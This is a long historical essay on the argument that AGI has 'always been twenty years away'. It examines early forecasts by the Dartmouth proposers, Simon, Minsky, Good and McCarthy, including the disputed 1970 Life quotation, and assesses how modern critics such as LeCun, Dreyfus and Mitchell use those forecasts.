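# The "AI has always been twenty years away" argument

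## What the Dartmouth proposal, Simon and Minsky predicted

"AI has always been twenty years away" is a common argument against forecasts that machines will soon match human intelligence. Its proponents point out that leading researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected such machines within about a generation and were wrong, and conclude that similar forecasts today deserve little trust. The argument is more than forty years old. Around 1983, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books responded to a publisher's promise of machines that would reason and understand speech by citing what Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had written in 1958.

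The first premise is about past forecasts. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their sources. He often found that later accounts did not match the originals. Some of the best-known quotations are repeated without their date or the sentences around them, and one may be a journalist's invention.

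Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people can do. Older authors called it "human-level AI" or simply "AI", and Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) treat AGI as the clearer modern term in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) argues that general intelligence was the field's goal from the beginning and that the newer label has misled journalists into thinking the effort is new. A timeline forecast is a statement of when AGI will exist, and its lead time is the number of years between when it was made and the date it names. The track-record argument is that present AGI forecasts should be distrusted because past ones failed.

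Most of the early forecasters worked in symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. When results fell short of expectations, funding and confidence fell too, and historians call such periods AI winters. Some date the first to about 1973, when the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its AI spending and a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support at all but two universities. That dating is disputable, since the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" because money for practical applications made up for the losses. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders. The forecasts that skeptics quote were mainly made earlier, between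 1955 and about 1970.

### The Dartmouth proposal, 1955

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name, contains no date for AGI. In the document, dated 31 August 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories proposed that ten men study the subject for two months the following summer. They started from the conjecture that one could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The ten would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve.

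The Dartmouth proposal predicted "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if well-chosen scientists spent a summer working on them together. This is a much weaker claim than predicting that all of the problems would be solved.

The Dartmouth proposal listed seven topics, which were automatic computers, language, networks of artificial neurons, the theory of how large a calculation has to be, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. For several of these, it acknowledged how little anyone had done. It called one of its ideas about language imprecise and without worked examples, and said the neuron problem needed more theory. Its boldest remark was that, although existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that used those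 machines fully. Brooks points out that the world then had only a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

The summer itself went poorly. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the organizers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500, and that the money came through only in December, when most people already had firm summer plans. Some invitees never came. Almost all the others came for short periods that did not all overlap, and there was "no real joint work". Only two parties brought results from working programs. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned to play checkers. McCarthy called the direct scientific result meager and thought the meeting mattered chiefly because it named the subject and, as he put it, nailed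 its flag to the mast.

So the group did not work together for a summer as planned, and strictly speaking nobody ever tested the forecast, though that reading is probably too kind. Muehlhauser cites Nilsson's report that McCarthy gave a different reason for the disappointment at a 2006 conference, which was that AI had turned out harder than the organizers thought. McCarthy may well have hoped for more in 1955 than he put into a grant application. The proposal is fair evidence of the founders' confidence, but poor evidence for the popular story that they expected to build a thinking machine in one summer.

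Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh made the proposal the first of five case studies of famous AI predictions. They classed it as a plan, which they treat as a conditional prediction that if someone does this, they will succeed. Because hindsight makes old errors look more foolish than they were, they tried to judge the plan only on what people knew in 1955, and found it surprisingly good. The four proposers had as good a claim as anyone to expertise on a machine that did not exist. They had learned what computers could and could not do by working with early ones. They divided the problem into parts, knew that exhaustive search through all possible answers was inefficient, and could point to earlier successes.

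In Armstrong and colleagues' reconstruction, the Dartmouth group was confident because its members had a record of building simple models of complicated problems and getting useful machines or theorems from them, and intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. Computers were already doing mathematical work that people considered highly skilled. Nobody had yet noticed what the field later called Moravec's paradox, that abstract reasoning takes little computation while seeing and moving take a great deal. In 1955 there was no strong reason to suppose that parsing an English sentence was harder than the arithmetic computers could already do. Armstrong and colleagues concede that any attempt to recover unstated assumptions is partly subjective, and that the Dartmouth group may have reasoned differently.

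Armstrong and colleagues also list objections a critic could have raised at the time. Philosophers had long described the mind as subtle and complicated. The recent successes of logic and information theory might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701, which Rochester had worked on, had 73,728 bits of memory, so expecting intelligence from such a computer meant assuming that most of what the human brain does is waste. None of these objections was decisive in 1955. Armstrong and colleagues thought the plan would have been ideal with more humility and a few qualifications about which parts might prove hard. But they call its predictions very wrong, because the tasks were all much harder than the founders supposed and remained unfinished in 2014. That verdict fits the founders' general expectation of quick progress better than it fits their one sentence about what could be done in a summer.

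### The four ten-year forecasts of Simon and Newell

Two years later, Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology made forecasts with explicit dates in a speech on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to problems such as production scheduling, and Simon told the audience that computers were about to move beyond such problems. Newell, of Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, co-wrote the speech. The society's journal printed it early in 1958 as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, so some writers date the forecasts to 1957 and others to 1958.

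*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reproduces long extracts from Simon and Newell's talk. Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, in which the goal is vague or no workable procedure exists. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy faces an ill-structured problem, as most managers do on most days. Simon and Newell said that they now had the elements of a theory of how people solve such problems using heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work, and that computers could use the same methods.

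They based this on a short list of programs and warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Their own program, written with Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. A computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music, which Simon recalled was in Palestrina's style of counterpoint.

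They based four forecasts for the next ten years on these beginnings and on the speed of the research. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Finally, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. Conversable Economist cuts off the fourth forecast after "qualitative statements", which would leave it almost empty, because nearly any theory in psychology consists of those. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording in a chapter on Simon's work.

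None of the four predictions is a forecast of AGI, and the first, about chess, did not come true until 1997, thirty years past its date. Skeptics still had reason to read them as being about more than chess and music. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, according to which the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess would have understood the core of human intellect. To people who held that view, a computer chess champion within ten years implied a good deal of progress on the rest of human intellect too.

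In the same speech, Simon made a much larger claim without saying how many years it would take. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that their powers would grow until "in a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser finds the meaning unclear but reads it, alongside the ten-year forecasts, as optimism about highly general machines within a few decades. That reading seems right. Simon described AGI but left the date vague, and he gave a date three years later.

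### "Any work that a man can do"

Critics most often quote Simon's prediction that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". They usually date it to 1965 and cite Simon (1965), *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. For example, AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online archive of failed AI predictions, lists 1965 as the year of the prediction and 1985 as the predicted year of arrival. But the sentence first appeared in a fifty-page book on management, Simon (1960), *The New Science of Management Decision*, which the 1965 volume reprinted. Counting from 1960, the predicted year is 1980. The 1965 date has some basis, since Simon kept the sentence in the reprint, but anyone counting his forecasts or measuring their lead times should count this one once and date it to 1960.

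The omission of the surrounding passage is more serious. Simon was discussing which jobs people would hold in twenty years, using a method he called "armchair analysis". After saying what machines would be able to do "technologically", he turned in the next sentence to what would happen "economically". He expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that required flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as some manual labor and driving earth-moving equipment; in some kinds of problem solving with no set procedure; and in some services that depended on dealing with others face to face. People would do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

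Comparative advantage, an idea from trade economics that David Ricardo made famous in the early nineteenth century, explains how to divide work even when one party is better at everything. Simon applied it to computers in a second text of 1960, an essay on whether machines would come to manage the corporation. The economist Richard Langlois quotes Simon's example in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). Suppose that computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time can then replace either a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of stenography. Because computer time is limited, the firm does best to use it for arithmetic and leave dictation to people, even though the computer is far better at dictation too. Simon concluded that the share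 of bookkeepers among employees would fall and the share of stenographers would rise.

He applied the same reasoning to executives. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, and the decisions were equally good, computers would make the investments and executives would handle the grievances. In a summary of the 1965 book, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* concludes more generally that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity.

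Muehlhauser thinks this context makes the usual reading of the forecast doubtful, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many areas and so may not have had AGI in mind. This argument has some merit. A machine might be able to do a job at a price nobody would pay, and Simon did not predict that machines would be cheap enough to replace people across the economy. He did not expect human work to end by 1980, though a reader who sees the sentence alone could easily suppose that he did.

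However, the context barely weakens the sentence as a claim about what machines would be able to do. The argument from comparative advantage is strongest where machines can do both jobs, and the computer is ahead in all of Simon's own examples. If he had thought that machines would be unable to hear a grievance or drive a bulldozer, he would not have needed economics to explain why people would keep doing those jobs.

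In the companion essay, which Langlois quotes, Simon also predicted that the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" would exist in "much less than twenty-five years". He expected machines to duplicate the brain's powers of problem solving and information handling sooner, writing that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". His one real reservation was about the body. He wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", which fits the jobs he expected people to keep. One can read these statements together as a rough schedule, with about ten years for thinking and twenty or so for the rest.

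Langlois, who admires the essay, thinks its account of how people and machines would divide work holds up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known forecasts about progress in AI research. Critics who quote the famous sentence are therefore right to treat it as a failed forecast about capability, but not as one about employment.

### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Minsky's early statements were more cautious than Simon's. In 1961, at 33, he wrote that he was very optimistic about the eventual outcome of work on machine problem solving, and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. The word "may" allows for failure, and "our lifetime" is not a precise period. Minsky died in 2016, so if he meant his own life, the statement had fifty-five years to come true.

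That same year Minsky and McCarthy publicly tried to persuade a skeptic, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories. Pierce had given a lecture on the limits of existing programs, and McCarthy objected that it presented a static picture based on obsolete practice. Minsky then offered some bets. He thought an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person could. He also thought it possible, though doubtful, that the same machine with more memory could be as intelligent as a human being "in fairly broad areas". Pierce called these nice bets and asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" He said he was no expert on computers, and he remained entirely unconvinced by those who were.

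Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was almost as doubtful as Pierce that human-like machines would come soon. In the early 1960s he told an audience that efficient machines for tasks such as recognizing patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer, and that designing one could require very penetrating insights. He said the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people and beginning to take over was "a long way in the future" and might never come. So not everyone who signed the proposal expected AGI within a generation. Muehlhauser thinks that Shannon's reputation at the time was probably higher than Simon's or Minsky's, and that someone who had spent more than forty hours investigating the subject would likely have ended up closer to Shannon's and Pierce's views. He wrote this with the outcome known, and he admits that after a quicker look, mostly at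 the optimists, he might well have believed them.

By 1967 Minsky had become much less cautious. Near the start of his textbook on the theory of computing, *Computation* (Minsky, 1967), he described machines that played games, learned to play them, and handled abstract problems and ordinary language. He wrote that he was convinced that a generation later "few compartments of intellect" would lie beyond the reach of machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which puts the date in the 1990s. The words "few" and "substantially" allow for exceptions, but this is a timeline forecast of something close to AGI. There is no better evidence of what Minsky expected, since the forecast comes from his own book and not from a reporter's account.

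### The disputed quotation in *Life*

Many people know Minsky's views from Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which *Life* magazine published on 20 November 1970. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers that no one could calculate. Darrach wrote that he checked this with other researchers. Many of them thought the timetable a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years".

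Minsky denied making this forecast, which would be the most extravagant on record and the easiest to refute, since its deadline fell between 1973 and 1978. According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, one of several sources that Muehlhauser collected, Minsky vehemently rejected the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and issued a letter against the article. McCorduck, in her own history, mentions a long rebuttal and reports that the AI community felt it was the victim of "outright lies". In an interview in a 1997 book, Minsky said that the quotation was "made up".

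There are plenty of reasons to distrust Darrach's article. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He wrote that the robot, with the right devices and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, collecting rocks and laying bridges over crevices, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

The opening scene is more damaging. In it, Darrach watches the robot roll along a hallway at about four miles an hour, look into one room after another, find a platform, push a ramp up to it and shove a block off the top. Bertram Raphael, whom the article names as one of the project's three leaders, told McCorduck that the laboratory was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or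 out of context. If Raphael was right about the demonstration, Darrach invented an eyewitness account, which makes it more plausible that he also invented quotations.

It is still unclear whether Darrach quoted Minsky accurately. Raphael and Minsky both had a reputation to protect, and Muehlhauser, who wanted to see the long rebuttal, could only ask whether anyone still had a copy. A wild remark would also have been in character for Minsky. Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him not to use anything Minsky would not say three times. Darrach may have printed as serious something that Minsky said for effect. This is only a guess, but it would explain both the quotation and the anger.

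Minsky's later description of his own views deserves no more trust than the article does. In the 1997 interview he said that he had believed in "realism", which he illustrated with McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser looked for earlier traces of the remark and found Minsky repeating it in 1981, but found nothing from around 1970. Minsky would also hardly have written in his 1967 textbook that he was convinced AGI would be mostly done within a generation if he had thought it might take four centuries. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people unconsciously edit their memories until they recall having been right, so one should go by what a forecaster wrote at the time and disregard later explanations.

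Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless cite the *Life* article, without comment, as their example of a claim that AI is just around the corner. The track-record argument loses little without the quotation, because the signed forecasts of 1960 and 1967 also failed. But a skeptic who leads with "three to eight years" is relying on the one forecast that the other side can reasonably reject.

### Good's receding date and McCarthy's wide range

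Simon and Minsky each left a few scattered statements, but the British mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good returned to the question four times in eleven years, so his forecasts show how one person's expectations changed. Muehlhauser collected the passages. In 1959, Good first estimated that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. The estimate assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that such a machine, once good enough, could design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow.

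| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", then an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probable than not | Before the end of the century | Up to 35 years |
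| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 years (14 to 34) |

In 1962 Good also estimated that the machine would cost 10 to the power of 8.7 dollars, or about $500 million. He gave an uncertainty of 1.0 in the exponent, which makes the range $50 million to $5 billion. His approach was to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, he thought, one could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, which people could then educate.

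Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date back sixteen years, though only eight had passed. This is the pattern that the phrase "always twenty years away" describes, here in the predictions of a single forecaster. But some of the added time may reflect a harder goal. His later target was an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, while his earlier target was a useful artificial brain. He also moved the date before his first deadlines had arrived. The year 1978 was still eight years away, and he had presumably seen that progress was too slow to meet it. Forecasters ought to revise an estimate on new evidence before it fails, even if all their estimates turn out too early.

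McCarthy's best-known forecast is at the opposite extreme from the one in *Life*. In 1977 a reporter quoted him as saying that further work in AI would need conceptual breakthroughs. "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", he said, with the Einsteins first, and he believed that it would take "five to 500 years". According to an article the following year, he gave the same range for domestic robots. Taken literally, the forecast covers every year from 1982 to 2477, so only the arrival of AGI before 1982 could have refuted it quickly. It is almost useless for planning. But McCarthy also explained that the range was so wide because AI needed new ideas, which no one can schedule the way construction is scheduled.

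McCarthy had probably not always thought so. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy started his AI project at Stanford in 1963 with the "then-plausible" goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Muehlhauser could find no trace of the "five to 500 years" line before 1977, and he guesses that in the earliest period McCarthy expected much the same as Simon and Minsky. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, by the mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was and to be wary of optimistic dates, and after about 1973 few experts spoke of AGI as a medium-term prospect.

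## How skeptics use the failed forecasts today

Skeptics still quote Simon and Minsky, but they use the quotes to support different arguments, and answering one often doesn't answer the others. Some conclude that people who forecast AGI are unreliable. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who expects human-level machines eventually, concludes that most of his colleagues have chosen the wrong method. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the failures to expose a mistake in reasoning, and the linguist Emily Bender places them in a long history of promises that bring in money.

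### Unreliable forecasters

The most familiar version is the track-record argument in its plain form:

1. Leading researchers have forecast AGI since the 1950s, and when the dates came the forecasts failed.
2. If a group's forecasts on a subject keep failing, its new forecasts on that subject deserve little trust.
3. The people who forecast AGI today belong to the same group, or forecast in the same way.
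4. Therefore, present AGI forecasts deserve little trust.

Writers usually make this argument by listing quotations and letting readers draw the conclusion. The popular history magazine American Heritage opened a 2001 article with Minsky's 1967 forecast and Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which it dated about seven years too late. It then quoted Minsky's 1982 admission that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Near the end, it discussed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that a new form of intelligence would rival and then exceed human intelligence early in the twenty-first century. The magazine called the assumption behind this prediction, that computing power must grow exponentially forever, "dubious".

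In 2001, American Heritage used both failed forecasts and the weaknesses of the programs of the day to suggest that AGI was far off. It did not use the disputed *Life* quotation. The writer had been a judge for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that try to pass as human in conversation, and could always spot the computer after a couple of questions. One program wrote that it owned two cats, then answered a question about declawing by writing that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers. Large language models (LLMs) have since made conversation a poor example of what machines cannot do, so anyone who reprints the list of forecasts today is left without the article's other evidence.

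The business professors Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith extended the list in Slate in May 2021. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost*, which quotes their essay at length, shows that they used the *Life* quotation, and repeats it without mentioning that Minsky denied it. Funk and Smith also cited Kurzweil's 2014 prediction of human-level computers by 2029, and added that he "talks more about 2045" as 2029 approaches. Kurzweil had already given both dates in a 2005 book, with 2029 for human-level machines and 2045 for a much larger transformation that he expected to follow, but their remark makes it sound as if he was moving his deadline.

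Funk and Smith were more interested in the harm such promises cause than in their dates. After IBM's Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, IBM sold it for use in medicine, and the consulting firm McKinsey predicted that nurses would become 30 to 50 percent more productive. IBM later withdrew Watson from drug discovery. In a 2020 survey, clinical staff who used a different AI system to manage diabetes gave it a median score of 11 out of 100, and only 14 percent would have recommended it. These are good reasons to distrust a vendor's claims about a product, but they are weak evidence about AGI forecasts, because helping nurses manage blood sugar doesn't require AGI.

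One of the online archives of failed predictions, current in 2026, lists 34 forecasts made since 1958, marks 20 of them as closed, and explains why each of those 20 was wrong. It includes the *Life* quotation, again without Minsky's denial. It also includes Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and a self-driving engineer's hope that his son would never need a driver's license, though neither is a forecast of AGI. Because every closed entry is a failure, such a list cannot show what share of AGI forecasts fail.

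Even a careful list of failed forecasts favors confident statements, because expressions of doubt don't help illustrate a history of failed optimism. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) avoids the *Life* quotation and correctly dates Simon's forecast to 1960. But it also quotes Claude Shannon's confident 1961 prediction that within 10 or 15 years a laboratory would produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame", and omits the doubts he expressed to another audience around the same time.

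If the argument is sound, an expert's prediction that AGI will arrive in 2030 should barely change anyone's confidence in that date. The argument does not show that AGI will arrive later, or that it will never arrive. Skeptics cannot simply substitute their own date either, because Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between the timeline predictions of experts and non-experts. Distrusting all forecasters leaves a person uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but many people who use the argument seem to want the stronger conclusion that it is far away.

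### Each technique in turn

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for work on deep learning, in which researchers train neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a company that is building an alternative to LLMs. His argument uses the same history for a narrower purpose:

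1. Since the 1950s, each generation of AI researchers has believed that its newest technique would lead to human-level intelligence.
2. Every earlier generation was wrong.
3. The present generation believes the same of LLMs, and has no better grounds.
4. Therefore, LLMs will probably not lead to human-level intelligence either.

Yann LeCun made the historical claim around the end of 2025 in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. Pioneer Works hosted the debate and posted it as *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, an automatic summary of the debate, LeCun said he had seen three generations of researchers claim that human-level intelligence was imminent, and that all of them were wrong. The summary lists the General Problem Solver and the perceptron for the 1950s, expert systems and a revival of neural networks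 for the 1980s, and LLMs for the present. LeCun's count varies. A chapter of his interview on The Information Bottleneck podcast, *EP20*, is titled "The AGI hype cycle has happened 6 times before". The numbers need not conflict, since three eras can easily contain five or six techniques, but he uses the idea of a generation loosely.

Good evidence supports the pattern. Mitchell quotes a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple neural network built by Frank Rosenblatt, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Newell and Simon meant their General Problem Solver to handle any problem that could be solved with rules of thumb, but they gave it up as overambitious in 1967, according to American Heritage. In the 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative spent heavily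 in the hope of building much more general machines, while companies bought expert systems. Mitchell explains that expert systems disappointed because the experts who supplied the rules also relied on common sense without realizing it. Nobody wrote that common sense down, so the programs failed in situations the rules did not cover.

Neural networks are an awkward case for LeCun's argument because they appear twice on his list of failures, yet LLMs are built from them and he won his prize for work on them. By Mitchell's account, the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but did not scale up to complex problems. They began to scale around 2010, thanks to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The enthusiasts of the 1980s were wrong about how soon neural networks would work, but it is much less clear that they were wrong about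 the technique itself. Someone who applied LeCun's argument in 1990 would have given young researchers the terrible advice to abandon neural networks.

History cannot settle whether LLMs are another dead end, but LeCun also has technical reasons for thinking they are, which he gave in the debate and The Decoder summarized. An LLM learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Because its vocabulary is finite, the model can assign a probability to every possible next token. But there are effectively infinite possibilities for what a camera might see in the next second, and LeCun said that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed for twenty years.

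LeCun also compared the training of machines with that of children. The largest LLMs learn from about 30 trillion words, or about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person half a million years to read. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes. (The Decoder gives a rate of 20 megabytes per second for the optic nerve, which would yield roughly ten times more over four years and strengthen his point.) A child learns within months that objects fall and that they still exist when hidden, while no robot can clear a dinner table.

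LeCun's alternative is the world model, a system that predicts how the world will change if it takes an action, so it can compare actions before choosing one. AMI Labs bases its version on what he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts an abstract description of the next state and ignores unpredictable detail such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

In reply, Adam Brown compared next-token prediction to natural selection, another simple rule that produced great complexity at a large enough scale. He pointed out that LLMs had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems outside their training data, and that researchers had found computational pathways for mathematics inside the models that no one had programmed. He saw no sign of progress leveling off. If he is right, today's researchers have better grounds for their forecasts than Simon had in 1957, and the failed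 forecasts of past generations don't show that today's will fail too.

LeCun has kept to his conclusion through 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that on April 1 he called it "complete BS" that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, an idea on which an industry had staked hundreds of billions of dollars. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling LLMs a dead end in July. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that on October 12 he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world. He contrasted AI that proves theorems and passes professional exams with robots that struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do without training.

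At the same event, according to a Korean report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun said that current AI merely replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. This is a significant concession, because those fields include the theorem proving that Newell and Simon started with and the programming on which all AI research depends. The rest of his case is mostly about the physical world, but AGI usually refers to intellectual work. A machine that could do nearly all such work but could not load a dishwasher would fail LeCun's test and still be, for most purposes, what Minsky predicted in 1967. Machines may also pass that test soon, since researchers have begun to use language models to control robots.

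The argument from past generations also applies to world models, LeCun's newest technique, which he believes will lead to human-level intelligence. He seems to accept this. In the April lecture he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence. He added that the problem was almost certainly harder than they thought, because in seventy years of AI "it's always been much harder than we thought". He uses the track record to lengthen his own forecast, which few people who cite it do.

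If LeCun's argument is sound, it shows that LLMs are the wrong method, but not that AGI is impossible or even far away, since another method might work sooner than anyone expects. Critics who agree with him about LLMs disagree about what should replace them. According to The Decoder, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has said for more than a decade that systems of this kind imitate language without understanding causes. But Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, whose failure is the first item in LeCun's history.

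### A recurring error of reasoning

Dreyfus made his case while Simon's ten-year forecasts still had two years to run. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he examined research on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition and found that all four had followed the same course. A program did something impressive with simple cases, researchers expected the harder cases to follow, and progress then slowed or stopped. Dreyfus compared them to the alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and went on trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. His argument does not depend on anyone's deadline:

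1. Success on a simple or narrow task does not show that the same approach will extend to general intelligence.
2. AI researchers have repeatedly inferred from such successes that general intelligence was near, and their approach has then stalled.
3. Present AGI forecasts rest on the same inference.
4. Therefore, the successes that present forecasters cite do not support their forecasts.

Dreyfus later called this inference the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early critic of machine translation. In the definition Mitchell quotes, it is the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI since their first programs, and that even a trivial improvement therefore brings them closer to it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing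 on the moon.

By using this analogy, Dreyfus assumes what he had to prove. The monkey's mistake is obvious because everyone knows that trees do not reach the moon, but nobody knew in 1965 how far symbolic AI would go. A person who called the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 a step toward flying across the Atlantic would have been right. The fallacy is to treat an early success as sufficient evidence that the final goal can be reached from there.

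Dreyfus's paper was a good assessment of the AI of his time. Armstrong and colleagues call his work "very prescient" and think it could have improved AI research if it had not antagonized the researchers. They also observe that the Dartmouth group, as experts, should by every reasonable measure have forecast better than Dreyfus, an outsider, but did worse. This makes his success harder to use as a guide, because people in 1965 had no reliable way to tell that he deserved more attention than the field's founders. He also got some of his own forecasts wrong.

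Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, traces AI's repeated cycles of optimism, heavy investment and disappointment to four mistaken assumptions. She starts with the fully self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020, then quotes a 1984 warning from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. He described a scenario in which, five years later, autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", every startup collapses, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. An AI winter began about five years after his warning.

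The first fallacy Mitchell describes is the first-step fallacy, which mistakes progress on a narrow task for a first step toward general AI. People have used the phrase "first step", or something close to it, for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The second is the assumption that whatever people find easy is also easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. People see, walk and hold conversations without noticing how they do it, so they underestimate how hard these abilities are and overestimate how hard chess is. In 2016 the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. Mitchell thinks this vastly underestimates what goes on in that second.

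She then turns to vocabulary, borrowing another idea from McDermott. In 1976 he complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed that the programs understood. He called such names wishful mnemonics and suggested that programmers use labels like G0034 instead and see whether anyone could still tell that the code implemented understanding. Mitchell finds the same habit in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. A program can beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name by picking up statistical shortcuts in the questions, and journalists then write headlines saying that computers read better than people. Fourth, she criticizes the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. Newell and Simon assumed this when they proposed that a system for manipulating symbols has everything general intelligence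 requires.

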